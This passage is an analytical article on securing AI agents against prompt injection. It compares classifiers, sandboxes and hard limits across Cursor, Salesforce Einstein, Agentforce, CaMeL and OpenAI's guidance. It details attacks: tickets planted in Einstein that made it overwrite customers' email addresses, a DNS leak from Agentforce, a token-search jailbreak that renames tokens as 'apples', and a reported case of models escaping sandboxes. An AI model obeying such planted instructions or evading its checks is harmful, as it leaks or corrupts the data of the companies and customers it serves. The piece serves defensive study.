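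Cursor made the change because of the fatigue that Simakov noticed. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them. Cursor reported that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

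These figures measure convenience. Cursor built its tests from 6,122 examples of its own developers' work, plus invented cases in which an agent reads secrets or follows untrusted instructions, but it did not report how many of the dangerous cases the classifier caught. The classifier decides whether the user's request justifies an action, and a planted ticket makes that hard to judge because the developer did ask Cursor to deal with the ticket. The classifier might well notice a password in a web address, but Cursor warns that the classifier can make mistakes, and *Agent Security* describes the run modes as best-effort guardrails "rather than a hard security boundary".

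The sandbox does not depend on a model's judgement, but it applies only to terminal commands. By default it allows connections to many sites that programmers need, including GitHub and the npm registry of software packages. An agent could therefore still download a malicious package like the ones in Tenet's attack. The package could not send what it found to an arbitrary address unless the agent reran it outside the sandbox, which the classifier would have to allow.

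Cursor's agent can still read files outside the project without approval unless the user changes a setting, so it could still find credentials where Simakov put hers. She had turned on External-File Protection, but it covers only creating, changing and deleting such files. Since 1 October 2026 users have been able to choose a mode that asks before the agent reads anything outside the project, and administrators on Cursor's Enterprise plans can require it for everyone. That mode would have interrupted the search for the Amazon credentials, but it would not have protected the token, which was in the repository among the files that Cursor has to read to do its work.

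## The limits Bargury recommends, and the case of Salesforce Einstein

In his July 2025 essay on the lack of progress in AI security, Bargury distinguished soft boundaries, which depend on how a model behaves, from hard boundaries, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. Cursor's classifier is a soft boundary, and Cursor's sandbox is a hard one. Most of Bargury's practical advice follows from this distinction.

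### Why Bargury distrusts soft boundaries

A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or tell it to do so in its system instructions. A developer can also pass each document through a second model that tries to remove any instructions before the agent reads it. Bargury compares this filter to an old defence against SQL injection, in which a program marks the special characters in a visitor's text so that the database does not treat them as part of a command. That program follows a fixed rule, which a programmer can check covers every dangerous character, whereas the second model only estimates whether a passage looks like an instruction.

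Software libraries now build database commands for programmers and apply the protection automatically, so Bargury considers SQL injection solved as a technical problem, although companies still have to use the libraries. He sees no equivalent for soft boundaries, where "there will always be a counter-example" because some wording will get through even when nothing in the system has malfunctioned. He argues that a hard boundary fails only through a software bug, which programmers can fix.

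*Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes a counter-example from Simakov's reworded requests to Cursor. She defined an "apple" as any string that starts with the characters common to a type of login token, then asked Cursor to find apples, and it complied. Cursor's developers could train the model to refuse that request too, but an attacker could replace "apple" with another word.

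Bargury can defend the claim that nobody can show a model has no counter-example, but he does not prove that one always exists. With ordinary software, programmers can sometimes prove that there is no route around a check. Others in the field accept at least the weaker claim about models. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the same Black Hat conference, called guardrails statistical measures that give no hard guarantee and predicted that attackers would bypass every one.

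Bargury acknowledges that hard boundaries require full knowledge of the environment and work best when a company keeps to one vendor's ecosystem. An agent connected to Google Drive, Slack and Jira spans several vendors' ecosystems, so the companies with the most connections will have the most trouble applying hard boundaries.

### How Einstein's boundary failed

In his essay, Bargury praises Einstein, the AI assistant in Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support cases. When an employee asks Einstein for the open cases, the model chooses a tool to search the records. Most agents would then give the results to the model, but Einstein's software puts them directly on the screen in a fixed layout, so an instruction planted in a case should have no effect. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes this as a deliberate sacrifice of usability for security.

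But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model could read them when the employee asked a follow-up question. In its first test, Zenity Labs planted in a case a made-up name for the user, and Einstein later gave that name when asked. In the next test, Einstein answered a question about the user's accounts with invented accounts instead of looking up the real ones. The planted text could still take effect five turns after it entered the conversation.

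An outsider could plant instructions without logging in, because many companies automatically turn emails or public web forms into support cases. The search results included only one free-text field, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters, so Zenity Labs spread its instructions over four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records it found, so the employee might never see the planted ones. When the employee asked what the first case was about, a natural question after seeing a list, Einstein replaced customers' email addresses throughout the database with one the attacker had chosen.

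The attack needed a tool that Einstein did not have by default. A company had to add Salesforce's ready-made action for updating customer contacts, which takes two clicks to install. Without a tool that changes records, the attacker could still make Einstein give false answers but could not alter the database.

In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury overstated the attack when he wrote that the attacker could route "all customer communication" through their own mail server. Messages the company sent to the altered addresses would reach the attacker, but messages customers sent to the company's usual address would not. The demonstration he lists shows only the change of addresses.

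Einstein also complicates the rule that hard boundaries fail only through bugs. Leaving search results in the conversation was a bug if Salesforce meant the model never to read them. But if Salesforce wanted employees to be able to ask about the results, the software worked as designed and the boundary covered less than people assumed. In either case, ordinary software could close the gap by deleting the results before the next question, though employees could then no longer ask follow-up questions about them. This fix wouldn't require anyone to find every wording an attacker might use, which is the advantage Bargury claims for hard boundaries.

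In July, Bargury wrote of Einstein, "You CANNOT inject instructions through CRM results," then added "Until someone finds a bypass" and promoted his Black Hat talk. His team had apparently already found one, since he said in early August that its report to Salesforce was more than 90 days old.

### What Salesforce fixed

Bargury gave the status of the Einstein flaw as "ticket closed". SecurityWeek reported that, according to Zenity, Salesforce was one of the vendors that had marked their flaws "won't fix". But in the reply Bargury published, Salesforce said that engineers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix. Salesforce gave no date and closed the case unless Zenity had more questions.

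Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025, almost four weeks before the talk. Zenity Labs says in an undated report that the attack "still works". The two statements conflict only if Zenity Labs ran its last test after 11 July. Salesforce's statement is somewhat stronger evidence because it gives a date and mentions testing, but it does not explain what the company changed. A fix for "the specific issue" may be as narrow as OpenAI's first response to the Drive exploit seems to have been.

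Later attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, tested a different hard boundary. In July 2025 another security company, Noma Security, reported an attack that used planted instructions to steal customer data. By 8 September Salesforce had stopped Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*.

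Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity Labs got around that control the following year. Its researchers planted instructions through a public form for prospective customers. When an agent processed the resulting record during normal work, it collected company names and deal sizes and leaked them through DNS, the system computers use to look up a site's name before connecting to it. An attacker can hide data in the name and read it when the lookup arrives. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

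Bargury expects a hard boundary to fail this way, through an identifiable gap that the vendor can close. The gap still exposed customer data, and Salesforce took about two months to close it. The agent also read the records and acted on what it found there, which Einstein's design was supposed to prevent.

Salesforce says Agentforce also treats each action the model proposes as a suggestion and runs security checks on it before executing it. These checks can stop an agent from exceeding an employee's permissions, but they are less likely to stop a change like the one in the Einstein attack if the employee is allowed to edit contacts.

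### The advice missing from the essay

Bargury promises a simple solution in his essay, then jokingly ends it mid-sentence with "Here's what we should". Readers have to gather his recommendations from the rest of the essay and from his company's products.

Bargury's clearest recommendation, made about Microsoft Copilot, is to leave retrieval to an agent that cannot search the web. A planted instruction may still mislead such an agent, but the agent has no tool to carry it out.

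He also values limits on what data an agent can send out. He cites Copilot's block on displaying images from web addresses, which closes the route the Google Drive exploit used. He also counted ChatGPT's check on image addresses as a hard boundary before his team got past it. A more general rule would block an agent from sending anything outside once it has read sensitive data. Software can enforce such a rule by recording what the agent has opened, without determining why the agent is sending something. Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI* advertises a product, Boundaries, whose rules can take into account "what already happened in the session".

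People who do not sell that product recommend similar limits. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises developers to split a job into parts that each lack at least one element of Willison's lethal trifecta. At Black Hat, Rich Harang of Nvidia gave the rule "Once tainted, always untrusted", which restricts an agent after it has read an outsider's text, even if it has seen no secrets.

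Bargury is less consistent in his marketing than in his essay. When Zenity brought its hard boundaries to Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, Enterprise Security Tech quoted him as saying that securing AI "requires understanding of the intent and the full context of the agent". Software can enforce a hard boundary, such as a ban on sending after the agent has opened a confidential file, but judging an agent's intent would probably take another model, which would be a soft boundary by his definition.

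### A ticket agent with and without the limits

Suppose a software company has an agent that reads support tickets, opens customers' account records and browses the web. An employee asks it to handle a ticket about an error message. The agent searches the web for the message, checks the customer's record to see which version they use, and drafts a reply. A planted ticket could make the same agent open other customers' records and put their contents into a web address that it then visits.

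The company could move the tickets and records to a separate reader agent with no web access that shows its answers only to the employee. The reader could still summarise tickets and draft replies from the company's own data. To look up an error message, the employee would have to type it into another agent that can browse the web. The software must not pass the reader's answers to that agent automatically, because a planted instruction could survive in a summary, much as the text in Einstein's search results survived until the next question. The software could safely pass on an error number from a fixed list, but that would not help with a new error.

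Under a no-send rule, the agent would keep its web access until it opened a customer's record. It could look up the error and then check the record, but if the record showed an unusual version, it could not go back to the web to read about it. The rule would also have to stop the agent from replying to the customer by itself, because an email can carry data out too.

| Task | No limits | Separate reader | No-send rule |
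|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up an error message from a ticket | Yes | Employee must type the search | Yes, before opening a record |
| Follow a link that a customer sent | Yes | Employee must open it | Yes, before opening a record |
| Research a version found in a customer's record | Yes | Employee must type the search | Only in a new session, from the employee's own request |
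| Send a customer's record to an attacker's site | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Give the employee a false summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The no-send rule depends on someone correctly deciding what is sensitive. Customers sometimes put passwords in tickets. If the company treats every ticket as sensitive, the agent loses web access as soon as it starts work, and the rule limits the agent as much as the separate reader does. If the company treats tickets as not sensitive, an attacker can plant a ticket that makes the agent leak a password from another ticket.

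Neither limit makes the agent's answers trustworthy. In one of Bargury's demonstrations, an employee asked Google's Gemini for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's. If the employee pays that account, the attacker gets the money without the agent making another tool call. The no-send rule also would not have stopped the attack on Einstein, because changing the addresses sent nothing outside the company. A separate reader would have stopped it if no model that could change records saw the planted cases.

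### What the limits cost

"The main issue with hard boundaries is that they nerf the agent," Bargury wrote, comparing them to a surgeon who removes a whole organ as a precaution. He complained that vendors under pressure to win users had been removing these boundaries. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had stopped Copilot from generating links, and OpenAI had confined Operator, its web-browsing agent, to a separate experimental interface. He wrote that all of these limits were gone by July 2025.

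Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of a more refined design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

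Under this design, the employee could still get emails about the first item on an agenda. The program would already contain the steps "find the first item" and "search the mailbox for it", so the agenda could supply the words "office move" but could not add a search for passwords. An outsider who edited the first item could still change the search term, and the rules would then have to keep the results from leaking.

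CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That loss of seven percentage points is much smaller than Bargury's image of a surgeon suggests. However, the proof covers only attacks that the rules forbid, and a company would have to write those rules for its own tools. The design also rules out requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. A company that wants an agent to work through tickets unattended may depend on such requests, so the benchmark could understate how much that company would lose.

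### The case for soft boundaries

Bargury grants that soft boundaries have some value because they work most of the time, are easy to add, and can protect an agent connected to many companies' services, where a hard boundary may not be feasible. His essay shows GPT-4o refusing to store a false memory that he tried to plant through a Google Drive document. Soft boundaries can also distinguish a useful request in a file from a harmful one, which a rule that blocks every web search cannot do.

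His strongest argument for them is that AI companies are trying to build systems that can solve any problem, including how to enforce a soft boundary strictly. He noted that benchmark scores were improving, then asked, "Do you feel the AGI?" The sarcasm is a poor answer to that improvement, because if models keep getting better at recognising planted instructions, an attacker may need so many attempts that someone notices, even if there is always some instruction that gets past the model.

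Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which a single injection attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. The success rate rose to about a third when the attacker had ten attempts, and to more than 60% with a hundred. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so current models may resist these attacks better. But Tenet's success with fake error reports suggests that low attack success rates on a benchmark do not always carry over to products.

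Google offered a different defence in August 2025, when it told SecurityWeek that it had deployed layered protections that fixed the type of attack Zenity had shown on Gemini, and that attackers rarely used prompt injection outside research. If attacks are rare, a company may reasonably accept a small failure rate in return for a more useful agent. That reasoning weakens as agents gain access to more valuable data, because attackers then have more reason to try.

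Hard boundaries may also become less dependable as models improve. In SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are*, a speaker named Hanson cited recent cases of frontier models escaping their sandboxes and attacking other organisations. Hanson concluded that trying to contain agents is futile and that companies should continuously monitor their trustworthiness and intent. An escape through a software bug fits Bargury's account of how hard boundaries fail, but his preference for them depends on such bugs being hard to find. A model that can find them quickly weakens the case for hard boundaries. Such a model would also be hard to contain by judging its intent, so Hanson's examples support using both kinds of boundary more than they support abandoning hard ones.

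Zenity itself recommends both hard and soft boundaries, in the order "boundaries first, guardrails second". It wants the hard ones to prevent harm and the soft ones to detect attacks and slow them down.

### OpenAI's advice to companies

OpenAI took nearly the same position in August 2026 in *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies that use agents. The guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends limits that still hold when an agent is mistaken or manipulated. It warns companies not to rely only on a reviewing model to prevent actions that must never happen automatically, and it tells them to test tools in combination as well as individually.

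In one of its examples, a coding agent working on a bug finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI does not assume the model will refuse. The repository's own rules block the change, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but the damage does not reach the finished product.

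The guide relies more than Bargury does on people approving important actions. It recommends showing reviewers what an agent proposes to do, which resource it would affect and where any data would go. Approval can allow useful tasks that a hard boundary would block, such as sending the ticket agent's reply to a customer. OpenAI suggests choosing thresholds that let routine work continue, which should also limit the approval fatigue Simakov noticed with Cursor.

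OpenAI treats lost usefulness as a security problem too. It warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards "less governed alternatives". An employee who cannot look up an error message through the company's ticket agent may paste the whole ticket into a personal chatbot, which the company's limits do not cover.
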